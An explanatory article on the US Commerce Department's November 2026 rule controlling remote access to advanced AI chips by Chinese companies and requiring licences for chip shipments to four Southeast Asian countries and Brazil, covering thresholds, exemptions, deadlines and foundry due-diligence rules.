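# The US chip rule of November 2026 and its effect on Southeast Asia and Brazil

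## How Chinese companies came to rent American chips abroad

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American artificial intelligence (AI) chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took legal effect on publication, on 19 November, but the public can still comment and BIS can still change it. It also requires a US licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. BIS cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that legally exported chips might be passed to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. The rule was soon described as pulling the five countries into the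 US contest with China over AI.

*US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026), published on the South African site IT-Online on 18 November, carries a press statement by Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group. Green tells investors that Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil have benefited from being open to everyone, including Chinese firms, and that Washington now wants them to be far more careful about whom they serve. That is a fair account of the pressure on them, but the article misstates who needs the export licence. It says that data centre operators in the five countries apply for permission to export chips to customers there. Anyone who ships the chips to one of these countries, or passes them on inside it, needs the licence, whereas a data centre operator normally receives them. Operators may need a licence under a separate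 part of the rule, the remote access control, if they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

### What an AI chip does, and how to rent one

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge amounts of simple arithmetic. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To use the model, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent a text or an image, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, and performs close to 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

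An "advanced AI chip" here means a processor powerful enough to fall under US export controls, such as the H100 and its successors. US regulators measure this power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

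A single chip is too slow to train a large model. Training sets the model's weights by running huge quantities of text through it and correcting the weights slightly after each batch. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a size that the largest models had reached by 2023, would take one H100 about 800 years at 40% of its top speed. Ten thousand H100s, sharing the work and constantly exchanging results, would take about a month.

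Answering a question with a finished model takes far less computing than training the model, but answering questions for many users still fills data centres. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 chips, and a service with millions of users needs many copies at once.

A company can rent chips that are on another continent. A data centre operator buys the chips, installs them in servers and supplies the electricity and cooling. The customer pays for a certain number of chips, by the hour or under a contract lasting years. It sends its program and data over the internet and gets back the trained weights or the model's answers, but never possesses the hardware. US officials call this remote access. For most purposes it is as good as ownership, as long as the operator keeps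 to the contract and no government intervenes.

In the November rule, BIS calls the hardware "advanced SI semiconductors". SI stands for Super Intelligence, and BIS explains in a footnote that it writes "SI" where it would have written "AI". AI researchers normally keep the term "super intelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. The label comes from Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. BIS issued the chip rule before that deadline.

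### Licences and the ultimate-parent test

BIS grants export licences case by case. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers sending a controlled item out of the United States, sending it on from one foreign country to another (re-export), and handing it over within a foreign country (in-country transfer). The regulations also apply to many goods made abroad with American technology, which matters for AI chips because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's most powerful ones.

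Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and sometimes the use. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, and the most important one for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that China belongs to this group and that US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately.

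BIS restricts chip exports by the buyer's ownership as well as by destination, to stop a company in Beijing from avoiding the controls by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. Even before November 2026, an exporter needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) was in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese under this test, however many holding companies are in between. Under the November rule, buyers in the five countries are exempt if they count as American by the same test.

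### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in rules issued on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". Whether a chip was controlled originally depended on its computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that it could sell without a licence because their data links were slower.

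BIS responded with a second set of rules on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-link test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls, and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. The new rules required a licence for the two obvious ways round the 2022 rules, selling slightly weaker chips and delivering to foreign subsidiaries, but not for renting chips.

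The next attempt was much broader. In the final weeks of the Biden administration, BIS issued a series of chip and AI rules, which the law firm Cleary surveys in *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The most ambitious was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule) of 15 January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, and for the first time it put the weights of some AI models under export control. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies would have bought chips with few limits, and arms-embargoed countries would have got almost none. All other countries could have bought chips up to a cap, with exceptions for small orders and vetted companies. All five countries in the November 2026 rule were in this middle tier.

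Chip companies and US partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, but it left the text in the regulations. As Morrison Foerster points out, parts of the rule had merely written down older BIS guidance, and for a year and a half companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied. The November rule ends that uncertainty by formally rescinding most of the text. It keeps a few pieces, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips.

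As a result, companies in the five countries could import advanced AI chips largely freely between May 2025 and November 2026. A Malaysian or Brazilian company with no Chinese parent could do so without asking BIS for permission, because BIS had said it would not enforce the only licence requirement that covered such a company.

### The H200 decision

While the replacement was pending, the administration loosened the controls on direct sales to China. In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100 and has more memory. The decision did not cover Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips.

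AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the terms for selling H200 chips to China. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications individually, subject to security conditions. The United States also charges a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through American territory on their way from Taiwan to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

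The US approved far more AI chips for export to China than companies delivered. Records released by a House committee list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

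By then much of the resistance came from China. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and it restricted imports of the H200 even as those companies ran short of computing power. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China had let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, and most of those had to stay outside the mainland. In early November, according to Reuters, some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to cross the border, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

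On 17 November, the day after BIS issued its rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne noted that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. A Chinese company that wanted large numbers of Nvidia chips at home in late 2026 therefore faced Beijing's import restrictions, an American licensing requirement and a supplier that had stopped shipping. Using chips abroad avoided the import restrictions, and renting them from a company that was not Chinese also avoided the American licence.

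### Why renting needed no licence

The legal basis for these rentals was a letter that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in January 2009, when cloud computing was new. A company had asked whether export rules applied to letting customers store data or run programs on its computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider sent controlled software or non-public technical manuals to a customer abroad, that would be an export.

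The company had explained that a provider cannot see what program a customer is running. In the same letter, BIS concluded that the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality either, because the service lay outside the regulations. The one limit was that an American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, but serving an ordinary commercial customer that was training a language model would fall well short of that standard.

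The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated the reasoning in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), which was about software rather than rented chips. Someone had asked whether a foreign customer who used a program on an American server, without downloading it, had received an export. BIS said no, citing the 2009 letter. The two opinions stated the agency's position but were not regulations, and BIS warned in the first that different facts might lead to different obligations. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

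Combined with the ultimate-parent test, this had the odd result that a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it probably could not have bought. Suppose a Beijing company wanted 5,000 H100s in a data centre in Malaysia. If it bought them through a Malaysian subsidiary, the seller needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused. If a Malaysian-owned operator bought the same chips for the same building and rented all of them to the Beijing company, nobody needed a licence, even though the engineers in Beijing would have had the same computing power.

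BIS had twice explained in writing why remote computing was not an export, and it kept that position when it wrote the chip controls of 2022 and 2023. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) calls this a loophole used by Chinese firms. The word is now the usual one, though it is slightly misleading because it suggests an oversight. But the service had become more valuable since the 2009 letter, which dealt with storing data and running set programs. By the 2020s, a customer could rent enough chips to train a leading AI model.

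The November rule closes the gap by attaching a new licence requirement to the chips, without declaring computing power an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Wiley Rein reads this as narrowing the old position considerably but not overturning it. The rule may also affect earlier projects. Morrison Foerster write that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who built such projects in reliance on the 2009 letter therefore face a dispute about their past business as well as the new licence requirement.

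## The new licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies

The remote access control, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies when a data centre supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. Group D:5 includes China, Russia and Iran, but the control is aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

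### Which chips, which sellers and which countries

BIS sorts controlled goods by classification number, and AI chips fall under 3A090. According to Cleary, a chip is in the upper category of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it also has enough processing power per square millimetre. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A lower category covers somewhat weaker data centre chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access control covers both categories, the servers and other equipment that contain such chips, and related software and technology. The control excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, which has its own category within 3A090.

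Whoever makes the transaction must apply for the licence. For new chips, that is usually the manufacturer, server maker or distributor that ships them to the data centre. The seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer at the time of the transaction. Awareness of a high probability that there is such a customer is enough, and BIS can infer it if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided finding out. If a data centre has publicly announced a large contract with Alibaba, a distributor cannot avoid the requirement by leaving the tenant's name out of the paperwork. It has a much better defence if it asked sensible questions and received false answers.

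The control also applies to indirect access. If a broker in Dubai rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre and sublets them to a company in Beijing, the data centre is still supplying a Chinese company, so a seller who knows of the arrangement needs a licence.

The licence requirement applies wherever the data centre is located outside the United States. Suppose a Japanese operator orders 1,000 H100s for a building in Osaka and has agreed to rent all of them to a company in Beijing. Shipping the chips to Japan, a close US ally, would not normally require a licence, but this shipment does because the customer is Chinese. If BIS had limited the control to a list of countries, Chinese companies could have moved their contracts to a country not on it. BIS can regulate a shipment from Taiwan to Osaka because it claims jurisdiction over AI chips made abroad with American technology.

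American companies have to comply as well. The exemption for American buyers applies only to the separate licence requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka to a Beijing company faces the same requirement as its Japanese competitor.

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a sale within the country is neither an export nor a re-export, and BIS uses "in-country transfer" only for transfers within a foreign country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The control therefore does not stop engineers in Beijing from using 1,000 H100s in Texas, but it would require a licence for the same chips in Osaka.

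### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and their data sheets give several speeds. Under the US definition, reproduced by the Mexican logistics group GOMSA (2026), a chip's TPP is the highest figure that any of its bit lengths gives. The speed used must be the one for "dense" calculations, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia often advertises a higher speed that its chips reach by skipping some of the zeros.

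Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 with this shortcut, or 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying the lower figure by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip then runs half as fast. The H200 has the same computing speed and therefore the same TPP. The next two chips in the table belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Nvidia chip | Dense operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
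|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| B300 | about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | about 60,000 | about 200 |

The B300 has a much higher TPP than the B200 mainly because Nvidia improved its 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for running finished models. A customer who trains at 8 bits benefits less from that improvement but still reaches the limit with fewer chips.

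A small data centre can exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips, and 95 of these servers are enough to pass the limit. Together they draw about one megawatt, whereas the largest AI data centres draw hundreds. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks also exceed the limit.

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had a more generous allowance for small orders. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, a buyer could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The allowance excluded buyers in China and Macau and was based on chips delivered, whereas section 744.24 is based on the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

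TPP measures speed, so the limit restricts how many chips a customer can use at once, regardless of how long it uses them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below 12,000,000 TPP, while one that rents 800 for an afternoon exceeds the limit despite getting a tiny fraction of the computing.

It is less clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power for "companies" from the listed places, while the law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, writes of "an entity". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses both the singular and the plural when it introduces the control. If an operator has ten Chinese customers renting 500 H100s each, every customer is below the limit, but their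 combined total is more than six times the limit. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address both the limit and the counting method in their comments to BIS. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator will count its Chinese customers together.

### What a Chinese company could still do below the limit

BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. How well the limit does this depends on how much computing power such models need. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they were released.

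A cluster of H100s at exactly 12,000,000 TPP performs 12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,500,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Chips in a training run sit idle much of the time while data moves between them, and 40% of top speed is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. That leaves 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations per second. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 167 million seconds, or 5.3 years.

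This estimate assumes that the developer uses 8-bit numbers throughout training and that the cluster never stops. With 16-bit numbers, the run would take more than ten years. To finish in three months at 8 bits, the developer would need about 16,000 H100s, 21 times the limit. A Chinese company therefore could not train a model this large in a useful time at a single data centre below the limit.

Smaller projects are feasible. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the size of the largest runs in 2023, would take a little over six months. Kaplan also attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same computing power. If that continues, developers will be able to train stronger models every year under a fixed limit on computing power. They can also adapt a finished model with further training, at a fraction of the original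 cost.

The limit does much less to stop Chinese companies from running models. At 13 H100s for each copy of a trillion-weight model, a company could run 58 copies on the 757 chips it may rent under the limit. That is too few for a popular consumer service but plenty for a research group or a government office. If BIS is worried about a single military or intelligence user with a capable model, a limit of 12,000,000 TPP gives little protection, because such a user may need only a few dozen chips.

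### Linked data centres and new customers

To stop operators from avoiding the limit by dividing chips among several sites, BIS counts "linked data centres" as one. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. An operator that supplies a Chinese customer with 400 H100s at each of three linked sites is over the limit, because the total is 1,200 H100s, or about 19,000,000 TPP.

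Adding linked data centres together works best against training. A developer who spreads one training run over several sites has to connect them closely, so they will probably count as linked. Answering users' questions is easier to divide because each answer is independent. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, install a copy of its model at each site and send each user to whichever site is free. The operators have not linked their data centres, but the customer is using them much like one. Whether BIS would add them together depends on whether a link made by the customer's own software counts, and on whether each operator knows about the others.

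Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider using separate machines for Chinese customers. Separating them could be expensive, because cloud companies save money by sharing one pool of machines among all their customers.

Operators may also need a licence if the use or users of their chips change after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Spain buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, and a year later it rents half of them to a company in Shenzhen. The seller did nothing wrong, because it did not know about the Shenzhen company when it shipped the chips. But US export law treats a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays where it is. The Spanish operator therefore needs a licence before it starts the new service. BIS makes the owner or operator of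 the data centre, or any other party making the transfer, responsible for applying. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

BIS also extended the control to American chips inside foreign-made equipment. Under the *de minimis* rule, US export rules normally do not apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, generally 25% or less, depending on the destination. That rule would have let a European company build American chips into a much more expensive computer system and sell the system outside US jurisdiction. Under section 744.24, anyone who knows that such a system is going to a data centre covered by the control needs a licence for the chips inside it, however small their share of its value. In practice the provision will seldom change whether a licence is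 needed, because AI chips usually account for most of the price of an AI server.

Some sellers have become stricter than BIS requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they will not supply them if any of their capacity goes to Chinese firms. Refusing an order is simpler than finding out how much an operator's Chinese customers rent, whether its sites are linked and whether those customers are likely to expand. If most sellers do the same, Chinese companies will have trouble renting even the 757 H100s that the rule allows.

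### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the licence requirement. A recommender system chooses what to show each user of a website or app, such as the next video on TikTok or a list of products in an online shop. It predicts from the user's past behaviour which items they are most likely to watch or buy. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses of the chips.

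The exemption matters to some of the largest Chinese customers. ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese internet companies serve hundreds of millions of people outside China, and their apps need a lot of computing power close to those users. Without the exemption, a strict control would have disrupted shopping and video services that have little to do with weapons or espionage.

The exemption for recommender systems will be hard to verify. The same chips can rank videos and train language models, and the operator of the data centre usually cannot see which they are doing. The technical difference is also shrinking, because developers now build some recommender systems on the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. A company such as ByteDance, which develops both, has an obvious reason to describe as much of its computing as possible as recommendation. An operator that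 relies on the exemption will probably want a written promise from its customer, and it may have to limit what the customer can install.

### The deadline for existing customers

Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit before BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can arrive under the old rules until 21 December if they meet BIS's conditions.

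BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, so applicants will have little guidance until it has decided the first cases. Under its general procedures, BIS has up to 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for further information. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore reach the deadline without an answer, even though the rule requires it to have a licence by then.

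An operator that does not get a licence can reduce its Chinese customers' share to below 12,000,000 TPP, end their contracts or find other customers. Some operators seem to be leaving the business. Nanos and colleagues write that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

The deadline raises a legal difficulty that does not arise with new shipments. An export licence normally authorises an event, such as a shipment or a change of user. If chips arrived in Malaysia in 2025 and continue to serve the same Beijing company in the same way, no such event takes place after 19 November 2026. BIS warns that operators without a licence will "face future export restrictions", so they risk losing their supply of new chips, which is a serious threat to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years. BIS does not say that the operator in this example will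 be breaking the law on 18 February.

### Were the earlier arrangements legal?

Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to defend their earlier projects for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's current position on the legality of those projects is open to challenge.

Much may depend on how the older control on Chinese-owned companies abroad is read. It required a licence for advanced AI chips "for" an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension" of it. The word "for" can be read in two ways. BIS could argue that if a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s only because a Beijing company had agreed to rent them all, the chips were for the Beijing company from the start, and the seller needed a licence even before the new control. Operators can reply that the chips were for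 the company that bought and kept them. BIS's 2024 text of the older control gives some support to the second reading, because its example is a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data server provider that runs a data centre outside China, not a customer renting from someone else.

In guidance dated 31 May, less than six months before the new rule, BIS (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad was still in force, even though the agency was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and so did not lapse with it. BIS also told "bona fide" data centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips if their activities were otherwise consistent with the regulations. This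 assurance protects only operators who were complying with the law, and whether renting to Chinese companies complied is disputed.

The answer affects future dealings in the chips as well as possible fines for past sales. US export law forbids anyone to use, service, sell or finance an item they know was exported illegally. If BIS established that sellers needed a licence for chips they delivered in 2025, the operator, its maintenance contractor and its bank could all be breaking the law if they continued to deal with those chips. If the old opinions protect the earlier sales, the operator only has to get a licence or cut back by February. Companies can put their case to BIS until the comment period ends on 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline.

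## The new licence for chips shipped to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries

The second part of the November rule requires anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil to have a US licence. This applies even if the data centre receiving the chips has no Chinese customers. The 12,000,000 TPP limit in the remote access control has no equivalent here, so even a shipment of a single server needs a licence.

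The licence also covers transfers within each country. A Malaysian operator, for example, needs BIS's permission to sell its two-year-old H100s to another Malaysian company.

Besides adding the five countries, BIS has restored its earlier licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. That requirement dates from October 2023 and at the time covered countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

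### The stated reason

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion. It describes this risk as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and as "unacceptable" a few pages later. The first description is a comparison, which implies that BIS has some idea of what a normal risk is, while the second is a judgement about how much risk the United States should accept.

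Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS does not support either phrase with evidence about each country. BIS also does not establish how much of the problem better enforcement of its existing controls could solve. The article adds that being a distribution centre, like Singapore, or having a complex electronics industry, like Malaysia and Thailand, does not show that a country tolerates smuggling.

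BIS may have evidence that it cannot publish, for example from intelligence or ongoing investigations. But without published evidence, a government that wants to get off the list does not know which failing it has to correct, and a company that thinks its country is on the list by mistake has no figures to dispute.

### The exemption for American-owned buyers

Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence. The exemption depends on reporting, and Morrison Foerster explains that whoever ships or transfers the chips has to file the reports. An American cloud company with a data centre in Indonesia therefore relies on its supplier to file them. The reports should give BIS a record of which American companies hold advanced AI chips in the five countries.

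Companies from other allied countries do not get the exemption. If a Japanese cloud company orders chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the seller needs a licence, although it could normally ship the same chips to the company in Osaka without one.

The exemption is less clear when an American company rents chips from a local operator. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". The ultimate consignee is the party that finally receives the goods, so if a Malaysian operator buys the chips and rents all of them to an American company, the operator is the consignee and the American company could at most count as the end user. Treating the American company as the end user would fit poorly with BIS's old position that a cloud customer does not receive the hardware. The American company can avoid the problem by buying the chips itself and renting only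 space, power and cooling from the Malaysian firm.

### Four buyers compared

The table shows which licences a seller would need for four buyers. The remote access licence is in addition to the others, and whether it is needed depends on the data centre's customers.

| Buyer | Licence to ship the chips now | When the remote access licence also applies | Licence needed before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
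| An American cloud company's subsidiary in Johor, Malaysia | None, if the seller files the reports | If the data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | None |
| A Malaysian-owned operator | Five-country licence | Same condition | None |
| A Brazilian university | Five-country licence | Same condition, which a university is unlikely to meet | None |
| A Chinese-owned operator in Thailand | Five-country licence and the older licence for Chinese-owned companies | Same condition | The licence for Chinese-owned companies |

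The American subsidiary in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has to check its customers most carefully. It can import unlimited chips for American, European or Malaysian users, but the exemption does not cover the remote access licence.

The Malaysian-owned operator might serve the same customers from the building next door, but its supplier has to apply to BIS for each purchase that a licence does not already cover, and wait for an answer. The American competitor receives its chips as soon as the supplier can deliver them, so a customer who needs computing power by a fixed date has a reason to prefer the American company. If the Malaysian operator also has large Chinese customers, its supplier has to satisfy both parts of the rule.

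A Brazilian university might want only one server with eight H100s, for research on crops or tropical diseases. The server needs a licence because it is going to Brazil, even though eight H100s are only about 1% of the remote access limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, had an allowance for small orders that would have made this purchase easier. The university can avoid the paperwork by renting computing power from an American cloud company, including from a data centre in Brazil.

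The law changes least for the Chinese-owned operator in Thailand, because its suppliers have needed a licence since 2023, but such a company will now find it harder to hide its parent. Before the November rule, a seller who believed that a Thai buyer was locally owned could ship without telling BIS. Now the seller has to name the buyer in a licence application, and BIS can look into the buyer's ownership before the chips leave. This is probably the best argument for requiring a licence for sales to every buyer in a country, since a control on Chinese-owned companies works only if someone identifies them.

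### Adding countries and punishing them

The secretary of commerce may add any country to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, and neither has to agree. A company that responds to the rule by moving its project from Malaysia to an unlisted country therefore risks Washington adding that country too, perhaps before the data centre opens.

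Commerce also says that it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. This warning applies to every country, including close allies. The department says it will consider several penalties:

- restrictions on imports from the country into the United States;
- new licence requirements for advanced AI chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- measures against the foreign companies and people involved, namely a place on the Entity List or a temporary ban on exports to them.

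The measures against companies are already in use. Exporters need a special licence to supply the foreign companies and people on the Entity List, and BIS often refuses it. BIS also issues temporary orders that cut a company off from American goods, usually for 180 days, and can renew them.

Penalties against whole countries would affect people who have never dealt in AI chips. A country's export-control status determines which goods it can buy without a licence and which exceptions its companies can use, so a downgrade could delay purchases of machine tools or laboratory equipment. Import restrictions could do even more harm, because they would affect exporters of furniture or coffee as well as electronics firms. The threat is credible in that the Commerce Department already runs the national security investigations behind US tariffs on steel and other goods.

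However, Commerce has promised only to "consider" these steps, and much depends on what counts as tolerating evasion. Commerce would have a much stronger case for punishing a government that knowingly protects a smuggler than one that has no law against re-exporting American chips or too few customs officers to check the cargo.

### What chip factories have to presume

The third part of the November rule concerns chip manufacturing. Many companies design chips without owning a factory. They send their designs to a manufacturer such as TSMC or Samsung, which makes the die, the small piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The manufacturer or a separate packaging company then assembles one or more dies into a finished chip and tests it.

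A factory may not know how powerful the finished chip will be. A dishonest designer could pass off an AI chip as a weaker product. It could also order dies with few enough transistors (the tiny switches in a chip) to look harmless, then have a packager combine several into a powerful processor. It is hard to judge a chip's performance from its design files, and some contracts forbid the factory to inspect them. BIS used to tell factories to be suspicious of products that had both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also be powerful enough to fall under the controls.

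BIS's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, reversed the burden of proof. A factory or packager has to presume that a logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) is an advanced AI chip for data centres if it is made with a "16/14 nanometer" process or a newer one. The first processes of that generation date from the mid-2010s, so the presumption also covers phone processors, network chips and many other products that nobody would use to train a language model.

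The January 2025 rule gave factories three ways to overcome the presumption, one of which depended on who designed the chip. A factory could accept a designer's own statements about its chips if the designer was on BIS's list of 33 approved designers, which included Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. None came from the five countries. Designers from Taiwan and many US allies could also count as "authorised" if they gave the factory information about themselves and their chips to pass on to BIS. From 13 April 2026 they also had to apply for approval, and their authorised status ended 180 days after they applied.

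A factory could also package the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or one of 24 approved packaging companies could package the chip and attest to the same thing. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS planned to raise the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

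BIS wanted a number that a factory could check without understanding the design, so it based the count on size:

transistor count = transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres

If a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as having 30 billion, even if the designer leaves part of it empty. When a package contains several dies, the factory or packager adds up their counts. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, far over the limit, while a high-end phone processor has around 20 billion and is well below it.

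### The closed routes for chip designers

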